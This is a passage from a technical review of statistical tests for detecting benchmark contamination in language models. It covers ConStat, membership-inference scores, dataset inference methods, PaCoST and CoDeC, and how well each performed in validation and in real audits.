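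Opoku and Banahene measured how much of the inflation is missed by comparing a model's accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. They fine-tuned four small models on 100 GSM8K questions each and compared the results with 100 questions they had held back. Training raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording the models had seen and by 19 points on paraphrases they had never seen, so comparing the two wordings would show only the 6-point difference. They estimated that the comparison misses 76% of the inflation, with an interval of 50% to 113%. In one of the four models, the gap between the two wordings had the wrong sign.

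New synthetic items avoid this problem because knowing the answer to an old question helps little with a new one. They are the most useful of the three for a maintainer who suspects that a model was trained on the benchmark.

Results from a different benchmark are hard to interpret. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 39.5 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, but the MathQA test that Dekoninck and colleagues used required the answer in a single token, which handicaps a small model trained to reason in steps. They don't attribute the gap to training on GSM8K questions.

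### Detection rates on deliberately contaminated models

To validate the test, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-Instruct-7B and Phi-2, on items from four benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (harder school science questions). They produced 70 fine-tuned models by varying the number of passes through the items, the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) and the wording. They left out 9 models whose training ended at a sudden jump in error. Of the other 61, 46 had trained on original items and 15 on reworded ones. Each model trained on only half of a benchmark, so its score on the other half showed the true effect of contamination.

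The test used 20 reference models from well-known developers and a p-value limit of 0.05. With rephrased items it detected 89% of the 46 models trained on original wording. With synthetic items it detected 98% of all 61. The best rival methods, which look for signs that the model has seen each item, detected 85% and 71%. (Some methods of this type also use another model for comparison, but only one.)

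The first difference is small, at 41 models against 39, but the second is much more convincing, at 60 against 43. Dekoninck and colleagues also set the detection limits for the best rival methods using the unseen half of each benchmark, which an auditor would not normally have. The one rival method that did not need this data detected only 22% and 16%.

Four of the 18 models trained on GSM8K show how the two reference benchmarks differ. All effects are in percentage points:

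| Fine-tuned model | True effect | δ from rephrased items | δ from synthetic items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original items, 5 passes | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama-2, reworded items, 5 passes | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama-2, original items, 1 pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Phi-2, original items, low learning rate | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The second model gained 50 points from training on reworded questions, but the rephrased benchmark did not reveal this gain. The fourth is the only one of the 18 models that the test missed when it used synthetic items.

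Across all the fine-tuned models, the estimates followed the true effects closely (r² = 0.94) but tended to be too high. On GSM8K, the estimate from synthetic items exceeded the true effect for 17 of the 18 models, and the average error was 3.6 points. An error of that size hardly matters for an effect of 80 points, but it would matter for an effect of 5. The overestimate may be partly due to how Dekoninck and colleagues measured the true effect, which was the difference between scores on the half of GSM8K used for training and the other half. If training on one half also helped with the other, that difference would understate the inflation.

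The 98% is an estimate of power. It can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate, because all 61 models had trained on benchmark items in some form. The evidence on false alarms comes mostly from the simulations.

### What the test found in public models

Dekoninck and colleagues first audited the reference models by comparing each one with the rest. They corrected for the number of tests with a procedure that aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. Tests with synthetic items gave five significant results. Tests with rephrased items gave none, but this is weak evidence that the reference models are uncontaminated, because such tests can miss a lot of contamination.

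They then audited 18 models from four other families, and three that led their size class on a public leaderboard in May 2024. These are the results from synthetic items with p-values below 0.01, with one of the three similar leaderboard models standing for all of them:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | δ (points) | 95% lower bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 7.6 | 4.6 | < 0.0001 |
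| Llama-3-70B | HellaSwag | 86.5% | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0052 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.0015 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.0024 |
| Llama-2-Instruct-70B | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.0026 |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.2% | 6.5 | 4.4 | < 0.0001 |
| Yi-34B | ARC-Challenge | 64.0% | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.0020 |
| Qwen-1.5-4B (chat) | GSM8K | 6.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 | < 0.0001 |
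| StableLM-2-12B | ARC-Challenge | 59.5% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.0068 |
| Experiment26-7B (leaderboard) | GSM8K | 74.5% | 7.6 | 3.2 | 0.0024 |

The Llama-2 result has outside support because the model's developer had reported contamination on HellaSwag. Yi-34B is also a fairly strong case, with large effects on two benchmarks.

Qwen-1.5-4B is a doubtful case. It scored only 6.5% on GSM8K, while the smaller 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 31%. A model that had memorised test questions should do better than 6.5%. Qwen-1.5-4B more likely had trouble with the answer format, slightly less often on the original questions than on the synthetic ones. Its p-value is still tiny, so a low p-value here can reflect something other than training on the benchmark.

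The StableLM result could be luck. The 18 models from other families had about 72 tests with synthetic items in total, so we would expect roughly one p-value below 0.01 by chance. There were four, and StableLM's was the highest of the four.

Small effects also depend on details of the analysis. The conference version by Dekoninck and colleagues lists four significant results for the reference models instead of five, without Llama-3-70B on HellaSwag. Its estimate for Llama-3-70B on ARC-Challenge is 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

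The three leaderboard models had much larger gaps when the comparison was with a different benchmark, at about 22 points on ARC-Challenge, 30 on GSM8K and 13 on HellaSwag. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection may be the cause. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and people often built new ones by merging existing models and adjusting the mixture to raise the benchmark score.

### When the reference models are contaminated too

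ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If training on the benchmark raised every reference model's score by 5 points, the curve would be 5 points too high, and an audited model with the same gain would have a δ of zero.

Dekoninck and colleagues accept this limitation and give three replies. The first is that contaminated reference models make the test conservative. They raise the predictions, so the test misses some inflated scores but doesn't flag uncontaminated models. This is right as long as the contamination is in the original benchmark. If the reference models had trained on the reference benchmark, the predictions would be too low and the test would produce false alarms. That is unlikely for newly written items but quite possible for a public benchmark such as MathQA.

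They also reply that auditing each reference model against the others helps find and remove suspicious ones. They removed Mistral-7B v0.1 for this reason, but kept Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-Instruct-70B to avoid raising the false alarm rate. This check finds models that differ from the group, so it can't detect contamination that the whole group shares.

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and relative scores are enough for that only if shared exposure helps every model equally. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a finding that contamination inflates scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. Suppose all models saw the benchmark, and small ones gained 4 points while large ones gained 10. The curve would absorb both gains and δ would be zero for every model, but the large models' lead would be 6 points too big.

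Exposure also varies a lot between developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the scores of four recent base models (not yet trained to follow instructions) before and after giving them zero credit for leaked items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points on average, while ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base lost 16.6 and fell from first place to last. ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway, so the 16.6-point drop is not an estimate of inflation. It does show that the choice of reference models matters, because a curve fitted to models like ERNIE would make other contaminated models look normal.

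*DualEval* (2026) tested the effect of contaminated comparison data. It predicted whether each of 18 leading models would answer each question correctly, based on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, then simulated contamination by changing some wrong answers to right ones. With predictions fitted to the original results, an altered answer looked more surprising than an unaltered one more than 99.5% of the time. Detection was weaker with predictions fitted to data that included the altered answers. The 99.5% figure overstates how well detection works in general, because the simulation changed only weak models' wrong answers to hard questions. Still, the comparison supports the paper's advice to keep old, clean results for later audits.

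Release dates offer another way to find clean reference models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released before the competition can't have trained on its questions. The researchers fitted

logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0),

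where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A positive γ means that later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. With 90 models, γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15).

This solves the problem of shared exposure to AIME 2025, but it gives one result for all the later models together, so a few inflated scores could go unnoticed in the average. A positive γ would also have been ambiguous, because newer training methods might help more with competition problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500.

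A maintainer can improve the comparison by keeping some questions private. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public part. This comparison would not reveal a gain shared equally by all 47, because such a gain would look the same as slightly easier public questions.

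### When difficulty changes unevenly between models

The curve corrects for a change in difficulty only if the change affects all models with similar scores in the same way.

Opoku and Banahene found large changes of this kind that contamination cannot explain. They wrote 40 new science questions with several wordings each and kept them private, so no model could have seen them. When they picked each model's answer by log probability, SmolLM2-1.7B scored 8.8 points lower on the first wording than on the rewrites. When they had the model write the letter of its answer, it scored 8.8 points higher on the first wording. Only the second gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 40 questions is a small sample. But both gaps are larger than any effect in the table of public models above.

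Rewording can also change difficulty greatly. Opoku and Banahene cite a 2026 reanalysis of ConStat's data by Xiao and Cheng, in which uncontaminated base models scored about 21 points higher on HellaSwag's original items than on the paraphrases. ConStat's curve would remove a 21-point difference that all models shared. If the difference were 18 points for some models and 24 for others, the curve would leave errors of about 3 points, which is as large as the effects in three of the HellaSwag findings.

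Dekoninck and colleagues say that GPT-4-Turbo may have given some synthetic items wrong answers, but they argue that this affects all models equally, so the curve corrects for it. They also say that GPT-4-Turbo may find its own items unusually easy, which would make its own results unreliable. Better methods of writing items, they add, would reduce both problems. The second problem may affect more models than they say, because a model trained on text written by GPT-4 might also find these items easier, and its δ would then be too low.

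The p-values don't fully account for such differences. The bootstrap measures how much the curve would change with other reference models and items, but not how far a single uncontaminated model typically lies from the curve. The simulations didn't test this either, because the audited model always had exactly the same quality on both benchmarks, even in simulations where the reference models' qualities differed slightly. With enough items, a 3-point difference unrelated to contamination would give a real model a very low p-value.

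Auditors can allow for this by raising the tolerated gap in the null hypothesis. With a tolerance of 3 points instead of zero, five of the ten results in the table would remain significant at the 0.05 level: Llama-3-70B on ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B on GSM8K, Yi-34B on HellaSwag, the leaderboard model and, unfortunately, Qwen-1.5-4B. It would be better to set the tolerance by measuring how far uncontaminated models, such as those released before the benchmark, lie from the curve.

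## How do weak signals from many examples become one verdict?

ConStat uses only whether each answer is right. A model's log probabilities provide a little more evidence about each item, and several tests combine this evidence across a whole benchmark. They start by computing a membership score for each item from the model's behaviour on it. This score is meant to differ between items the model saw in training and items it didn't. Most of the tests then compare the benchmark's membership scores with those of clean controls, which are items known to be unseen and drawn from the same distribution.

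### Three membership scores

The simplest membership score is the loss, which is the average log probability per token with the minus sign removed. The four-token answer with a total log probability of −1.7 has a loss of about 0.43. Predictable sentences have a low loss even if the model never trained on them.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, tried to get around this with a score called Min-K% Prob (Min-K%). They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a seen text is less likely to. The score is the average log probability of the k% least likely tokens in the text, and they set k to 20.

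Two texts can have almost the same loss but very different Min-K% scores. If every token in one ten-token text has a probability of 0.5, and another has eight tokens at 0.9 and two at 0.05, their losses are 0.69 and 0.68. Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens in each text and gives −0.69 and −3.0, so the first text looks more like training data.

An auditor can also allow for predictable text by computing the loss under a single reference model that has not seen the text. (Unlike ConStat's reference models, this one only shows how predictable each text is.) The score is the ratio of the two models' perplexities, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

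ratio = exp(loss under the audited model − loss under the reference model).

If a text's loss is 2.0 under the tested model and 2.3 under the reference model, the ratio of their perplexities is 0.74. An easy text has a low loss under both models, so its ratio stays near 1. A suitable reference model is hard to find because it should have trained on text similar to the tested model's but with little overlap, and most developers collect their text from the same web.

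### How weak are the scores?

Researchers usually rate a membership score by its AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen seen item above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured AUCs on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's makers had set part of it aside for testing, so seen and unseen texts came from the same sources and periods. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates:

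| Source of the texts | Loss | Min-K% | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

No AUC reached 0.6 except on GitHub. Duan and colleagues attribute this partly to developers training large models with a single pass through an enormous amount of text. AUCs rose when models made more passes. The researchers also point out that the line between seen and unseen text is blurry, since on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia texts appeared in the training data.

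### A test that detected dates

Membership scores had looked better than this because of the data researchers tested them on. Shi and colleagues built a test set called WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. Its 394 seen pages dated from before 2017, and its 394 unseen pages were created in 2023 or later, after the models' training. On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss.

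The two groups differ in more than exposure, because pages about recent events mention people and things that older text doesn't. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) checked whether this explained the result. Min-K% had an AUC near 0.7 on WikiMIA, but near 0.5 on Wikipedia text from the Pile, where the seen and unseen text cover the same period.

They then replaced WikiMIA's old pages with Wikipedia text from the part of the Pile that Pythia had not trained on. Pythia had now trained on neither group, so a score that measured exposure should have had an AUC of 0.5, but it was still about 0.7. Min-K% had been separating old articles from new ones. Duan and colleagues independently traced the earlier success to the same difference in dates.

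WikiMIA is still in use. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a new membership score, reports results on both WikiMIA and MIMIR, a better-matched collection from Duan and colleagues. WikiMIA-24, an updated version, probably has the same flaw because it only moves the cutoff date, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes.

### Why a thousand weak scores can be enough

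A score that is nearly useless on one item can still separate two large groups. Suppose a score has an efficacy of 0.2, meaning that the averages for seen and unseen items are 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is 0.56, close to the reference model's AUC on the whole Pile. With a cutoff halfway between the two averages, an auditor would classify only 54% of items correctly.

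Averages are much steadier than single scores. The average of m independent scores typically misses the true mean by one standard deviation divided by √m. This typical miss is called the standard error. For the difference between two groups of m items, it is √(2/m) standard deviations. If the benchmark is fully seen and the observed gap is exactly 0.2, the results are:

| Items in each group | Standard error of the difference | Gap ÷ standard error | p-value |
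|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 0.000004 |

The score classifies single items no better in the last row than in the first. Averaging has cancelled most of the noise in individual scores while leaving the gap in place.

The gap shrinks if the model saw only part of the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues show that the expected gap is the efficacy multiplied by the exposed fraction, the share of the benchmark's items that the model saw. If the model saw 10% of the items, the gap is 0.02 and the ratio in the last row falls from 4.5 to 0.45, which is no evidence at all. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, their approximate formula for the number of items is

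m = (2.486 / (exposed fraction × efficacy))².

This assumes that the auditor knows the mean score of unseen items exactly. An auditor who estimates it from an equal number of clean controls needs twice as many benchmark items. With an efficacy of 0.2, the auditor needs about 310 if the model saw all of them, 1,240 if it saw half, and 31,000 if it saw a tenth, which is more than most benchmarks contain.

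The formula assumes a bell curve and is too optimistic when the number it gives is small. Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of model and text in which seen and unseen texts were well matched. In all nine, the power was below the predicted 80%, and in one it was as low as 1%. Simulating the actual test on the control items gave much better estimates.

How well a test works also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues gave a small Pythia model extra training on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, with four copies of each planted item. The gap in loss between seen and unseen items was wider than in a matched model with no planted items, by 1.01 standard deviations for verbatim copies and 0.70 for paraphrases. For answers without their questions, the difference was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Combining this score across more items would not help an auditor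 detect that last kind of leak.

Adding items doesn't correct a bad comparison either. If the clean controls differ from the benchmark by 0.2 standard deviations because they are newer, a model that never saw the benchmark would give the same p-values as in the table, including about 0.000004 with 1,000 items in each group. Averaging over more items reduces noise but not bias, so a larger mismatched sample makes a false alarm more likely.

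### LLM Dataset Inference

Maini and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test called LLM Dataset Inference. They designed it for copyright disputes, in which an author compares published text with unpublished drafts. In a benchmark audit, the suspect set is the benchmark and the clean controls are similar items that nobody has published. The test has five steps:

1. Split the suspect set and the controls into two parts each, A and B.
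2. Compute 52 membership scores for every item. Many of them overlap. They include the loss, Min-K%, comparisons with reference models and comparisons between a text and a version of it with typos or synonyms.
3. On the A parts, fit a linear model that predicts 0 for suspect items and 1 for controls. This gives each of the 52 scores a weight.
4. Use these weights to turn each item in the B parts into one number.
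5. Run a one-sided t-test on the B parts.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect items' mean is at least as high as the controls' mean. A significantly lower mean counts as evidence of training.

The weights are necessary because no score worked on every kind of text. One score, which compares a text with a copy reworded with synonyms, did well on philosophy papers but had an AUC below 0.5 on medical abstracts. The split is necessary because some of the 52 scores will differ between the two groups by luck. A linear model fitted to those differences would seem to separate the groups if the auditor tested it on the same items.

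Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten random splits and combined the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

This rule is strict because the combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten. For example, ten p-values of 0.01 combine to about 0.096.

A test of the method on Pythia used 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each of the Pile's 20 subsets. With the 12-billion-parameter model, every p-value was below the chosen limit of 0.1, and many were below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. A check for false alarms compared two groups of 500 unseen texts from each subset, and all 20 p-values were above 0.1.

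This is good evidence that the method can combine weak scores into a strong result, but the conditions were favourable. Every suspect text in the positive tests had been in the training data, so the exposed fraction was 100%. The absence of false alarms shows that the arithmetic works when the controls match, as they did here because both groups came from the same set-aside data. An auditor's own controls may not match.

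Matching the suspect and control sets is especially important with a linear model, because it learns any difference between them, whether or not training caused it. Maini and colleagues say the central limitation of their method is that the controls must come from the same distribution as the suspect set and have stayed private. Maintainers have such controls if they held back a random part of the benchmark before releasing it, but most didn't.

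Controls can fail to match even when they seem ideal. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They then ran LLM Dataset Inference on two groups of posts that the model had not trained on. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

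The researchers took 5 to 25 passages from each post. Passages from the same post share a topic and resemble each other, so they aren't independent, and the t-test overstates the evidence. The same problem would affect a benchmark with several questions about each passage.

### Writing the controls with another model

Zhao and colleagues' solution, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, is to generate the controls. They cut the suspect texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a separate language model on some of them. They split each remaining passage into a beginning and an ending, and this model writes a new ending for each beginning. The original endings become the suspect set and the new endings become the controls.

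Generated text still differs a little from human text, so the method needs a way to subtract that difference. Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell original endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the audited model's membership scores. Each classifier outputs c, the probability that an ending is generated. The null hypothesis is

mean of [c_comb(generated) − c_comb(original)] ≤ mean of [c_text(generated) − c_text(original)],

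where "comb" is the classifier with the membership scores. The test gives a positive result only if the membership scores help to tell the endings apart.

With a p-value threshold of 0.05, the method was right about both the seen and unseen parts of all 16 Pile subsets tested. Some results were close to the threshold, with p-values of 0.04 for seen Wikipedia text and 0.06 for unseen text from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. For the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for seen text and 0.13 for unseen text.

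One possible flaw is that the audited model's scores might help the classifier spot generated text even if the model never trained on the originals, because the model knows a lot about language and the classifier is a tiny network trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues partly prevent this by restricting the weights on the scores. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human text, but training on the originals makes them easier to predict. The restriction stops the classifier from treating ease of prediction as a sign that text was generated.

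The method also needs a lot of text. The experiments used 2,000 passages for the comparison and separate passages to train the generator. Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method has too little statistical power on a benchmark of typical size.

### Confidence on original and reworded questions

*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) uses a reworded copy of each question as its control. The audited model answers both versions. After each answer, the auditor asks the model whether that answer is correct and records the probability the model gives to "Yes". This probability is the model's confidence, written c for the original question and c′ for the reworded one.

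The test is a paired t-test on the differences c − c′. Its null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero or less, and Zhang and colleagues reject it when the p-value is below 0.05. Pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty, because a hard question is hard in both versions. The test needs only the probability of a word in the model's reply, which more interfaces provide than the log probability of a supplied text.

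To validate the test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a benchmark newer than either model. The test gave p-values of 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on those questions, and 0.92 and 0.75 on 400 questions the models had not trained on. It still worked with 100 questions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested ten public models on six benchmarks, using 400 items from each. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. They conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks are suspect to some degree. That conclusion assumes that rewording doesn't affect an uncontaminated model's confidence, which they checked on only one set of questions. But rewording can make a question clumsier or remove a useful cue. Four of the 24 positive results were on HellaSwag, where uncontaminated models showed a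 21-point gap between original and paraphrased items.

### Adding other items to the prompt

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no controls for the benchmark. It measures how a model's predictions for one item change when another item from the same benchmark comes before it (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*).

An example usually helps a model that has not seen the benchmark, because it shows the questions' style and format. A model that trained on the benchmark has already learned these, and the extra text may disrupt what it memorized. Zawalski and colleagues compare this to giving a mathematician a stack of old Olympiad problems during the competition, which helps someone who has never seen one but not someone who has already practised on all of them.

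For each item x, the auditor calculates

Δ(x) = average log probability of x after another item − average log probability of x alone.

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. It has no null hypothesis or p-value. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a red flag, and also advise suspicion when a model's score is far from other models' scores on the same benchmark. The second rule is needed because some unseen datasets score as high as 60%, for example when their items are so varied that an extra one only distracts the model.

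The method separated seen from unseen datasets across 13 models with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. (This AUC is for whole datasets, so it can't be compared with the AUCs for single texts above.) The unseen datasets were newer than the models, and many were of a different kind from the training data, so some of this success could come from differences like those in WikiMIA. More convincingly, when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a range of datasets, the score rose above 90% every time.

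A high score from this method doesn't show that the benchmark itself was in the training data. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a model also had a high score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on altered versions of the questions raised the score too. This sensitivity to related data makes the method harder to evade, but a score of 90% doesn't mean the model saw 90% of the items.

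### Using only the model's replies

All the methods above need probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, use only the text of the model's replies. They take five open models that have not trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it to see how models reply with and without exposure.

Most items make little difference to the replies, so the method keeps only those that do. An item qualifies if, for all five pairs, fine-tuning moves the reply closer to the dataset's answer by more than 0.30 on a scale of similarity in meaning. The auditor then gives these items to the audited model. An item counts as positive if, for every pair, the audited model's reply is closer to the fine-tuned copy's reply than to the original model's by more than 0.30, and as negative otherwise.

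If more items are positive than negative, the auditor concludes that the model trained on the dataset. This majority rule doesn't produce a p-value, so the rule itself doesn't set the false alarm rate.

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 trained and 20 untrained models on each of four datasets and got all 160 results right. In a harder experiment, they split each dataset in half, trained models on one half and tested for the other. The method gave 5 false alarms in 100 tests, which is fairly good because the two halves were as similar as clean controls would be.

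The four datasets contain instructions with written answers, which let a model reproduce distinctive wording. Many benchmarks have single-letter or single-number answers, and the method discards any reply shorter than 20 bytes. The method also became unreliable when a model had trained on less than half of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues argue that dataset inference isn't meant for such cases, but benchmark maintainers may well encounter them.

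## How reliable are these verdicts on real benchmarks?

The developers of these tests mostly validated them on large collections of text, with well-matched controls or with models they had contaminated on purpose. Zarzecki and colleagues tried three of the tests (LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC) under conditions closer to a real benchmark audit. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters and knew which of the tested datasets each model had trained on. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

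Each verdict applied to one model and one split of a dataset. Many datasets have a training split, which developers are free to train on, and a test split for measuring the result. If a model trained only on the training split, a reliable contamination test should flag that split but not the test split.

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
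| Pythia, on four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, on three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, on two medical exams | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, on three fine-tuning datasets | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| Total correct | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The 60% is worse than it sounds, because most of the splits were unseen. An auditor who ran no test and always answered "not trained" would have been right 220 times out of 335. Only LLM Dataset Inference did better than this rule, with 105 correct verdicts against 96. (CoDeC can also give an inconclusive result, which counts here as not correct.)

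These percentages are a rough guide. Zarzecki and colleagues ran the tests with default settings, and many of the verdicts involve closely related models and the same data, so those verdicts aren't independent.

### When the controls differ from the benchmark

LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pile, where the controls came from the Pile's own set-aside data. Its only mistakes there were failures to detect web pages from Common Crawl, one at each of the four model sizes.

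The test did much worse on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2 was trained on the training split of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a set of reading questions that require some arithmetic. The test flagged all three training splits in all three sizes of the model. An auditor who didn't know the training data could not have told from these results that MMLU and DROP were false alarms.

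The controls in this experiment were the benchmarks' test splits. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits may differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the statistical test detected this difference. They didn't check this explanation directly, but their results for PLLuM, a family of Polish models, support it. The test flagged the training split of PLLuM's alignment data (used in a late stage of training) for all 11 models, although only three had trained on it. Some of the others were base models that had not reached that stage. Since the result was the same whether or not a model had trained on the data, it probably comes from the data itself.

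The positive result on GSM8K was probably a real detection. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built matched sets of seen and unseen text for OLMo 2. On GSM8K, a classifier using only the words in each item could barely tell the two sets apart (AUC 0.52). Randomly chosen training items also matched the unseen ones about as well as carefully selected ones did.

Mismatched controls can also hide exposure. Shi, Xiang and colleagues made a second version of their data in which they picked the seen texts at random instead of matching them to the unseen ones. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUC of the loss by 0.29 but lowered the AUC of another score, which adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses, by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't assume that a mismatch will shift the result in a particular direction. The largest change among the 14 scores in the study was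 0.42.

An auditor can check for a mismatch between the benchmark and the controls by training a classifier to tell them apart without using the audited model. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets differ in content, and the membership scores may reflect that difference. Shihab and colleagues make this check a condition for trusting an audit. Six of their comparisons failed it, with classifier AUCs of about 0.95, because the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. Zhao and colleagues point out that an author could deliberately supply mismatched controls to falsely accuse a developer, and the check also guards against this.

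LLM Dataset Inference also missed 25 of the 48 splits that the models had trained on. It failed to detect the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, in any of the seven medical models. On two of PLLuM's fine-tuning datasets, it detected one of 12 cases of training. The evaluation sets for those two datasets were small, at about 1,600 and 1,150 examples.

### Too little text to write good controls

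Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a language model to write its controls. That model has to learn the benchmark's style from the benchmark itself, which may be too small for this.

Zarzecki and colleagues simulated this problem by using only 2,000 texts from each part of the Pile. A classifier using only the text could tell original endings from generated ones with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. Adding the audited model's membership scores raised the AUC by at most about 0.03. The method relies on this increase, so there was very little signal for it to detect.

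The method got 12 of 32 verdicts right and detected none of the 16 sets seen in training. Its four positive results were all false alarms on unseen text from Hacker News, a discussion site. On OLMo 2, it got 13 of 15 verdicts right, largely because 12 of the splits were unseen and it nearly always returned "not trained". It detected the GSM8K training split in only one of the three models, and GSM8K's test split was too small for the method to run.

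To test whether the shortage of text was to blame, they repeated the Pile experiment with controls that the method's developers had released. The model that generated those controls had been trained on nearly all of each Pile subset. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23.

More text removed the false alarms, but the method still detected only 7 of the 16 seen sets. It found the Hacker News text in all four models and the European Parliament proceedings in three, but missed the Common Crawl and Stack Exchange text every time. Better settings might improve on this, but a maintainer can't do much about the shortage of text because the benchmark's size is fixed.

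### Similar scores for seen and unseen splits

CoDeC flagged all 32 of the Pile sets, though Pythia had trained on only 16 of them. On Common Crawl text, the seen sets scored between 0.86 and 0.88 and the unseen sets between 0.84 and 0.86. On the parliamentary proceedings, the unseen sets scored slightly higher than the seen ones.

This fits the high scores that CoDeC's developers found on unseen MMLU questions. The method detects familiarity with a kind of text, which can be useful, but a maintainer can't use it to determine whether a model trained on the test split. A developer who used only the public training split, as its publishers intended, could get the same score as one who trained on the test questions.

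The fixed cutoffs also worked badly. The audit treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of contamination and a score below 0.6 as a sign of none. Three OLMo 2 models had trained on the GSM8K training split, but their scores on it were 0.86 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.56 for 7 billion and 0.17 for 13 billion. The largest of the three scored higher on the test split, which it had not seen, and that score fell in the inconclusive range between 0.6 and 0.8.

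Zarzecki and colleagues think CoDeC is more useful for comparing many models on the same dataset. They compared Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, three model families whose training data is not fully public. Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the other two, and was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag on GSM8K's training split. The researchers concluded that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on that split.

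Comparing models helps because any difference between GSM8K's two splits is the same for every model, so it can't explain on its own why the test flagged some families and not others. But the conclusion about Gemma 3 depends partly on a negative result, and when it was known which splits a model had seen, the test missed about half of them.

### Untested assumptions

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and found that the methods relied on eight main assumptions. Their experiments and earlier work showed that six of these can fail, and nobody had properly tested the other two.

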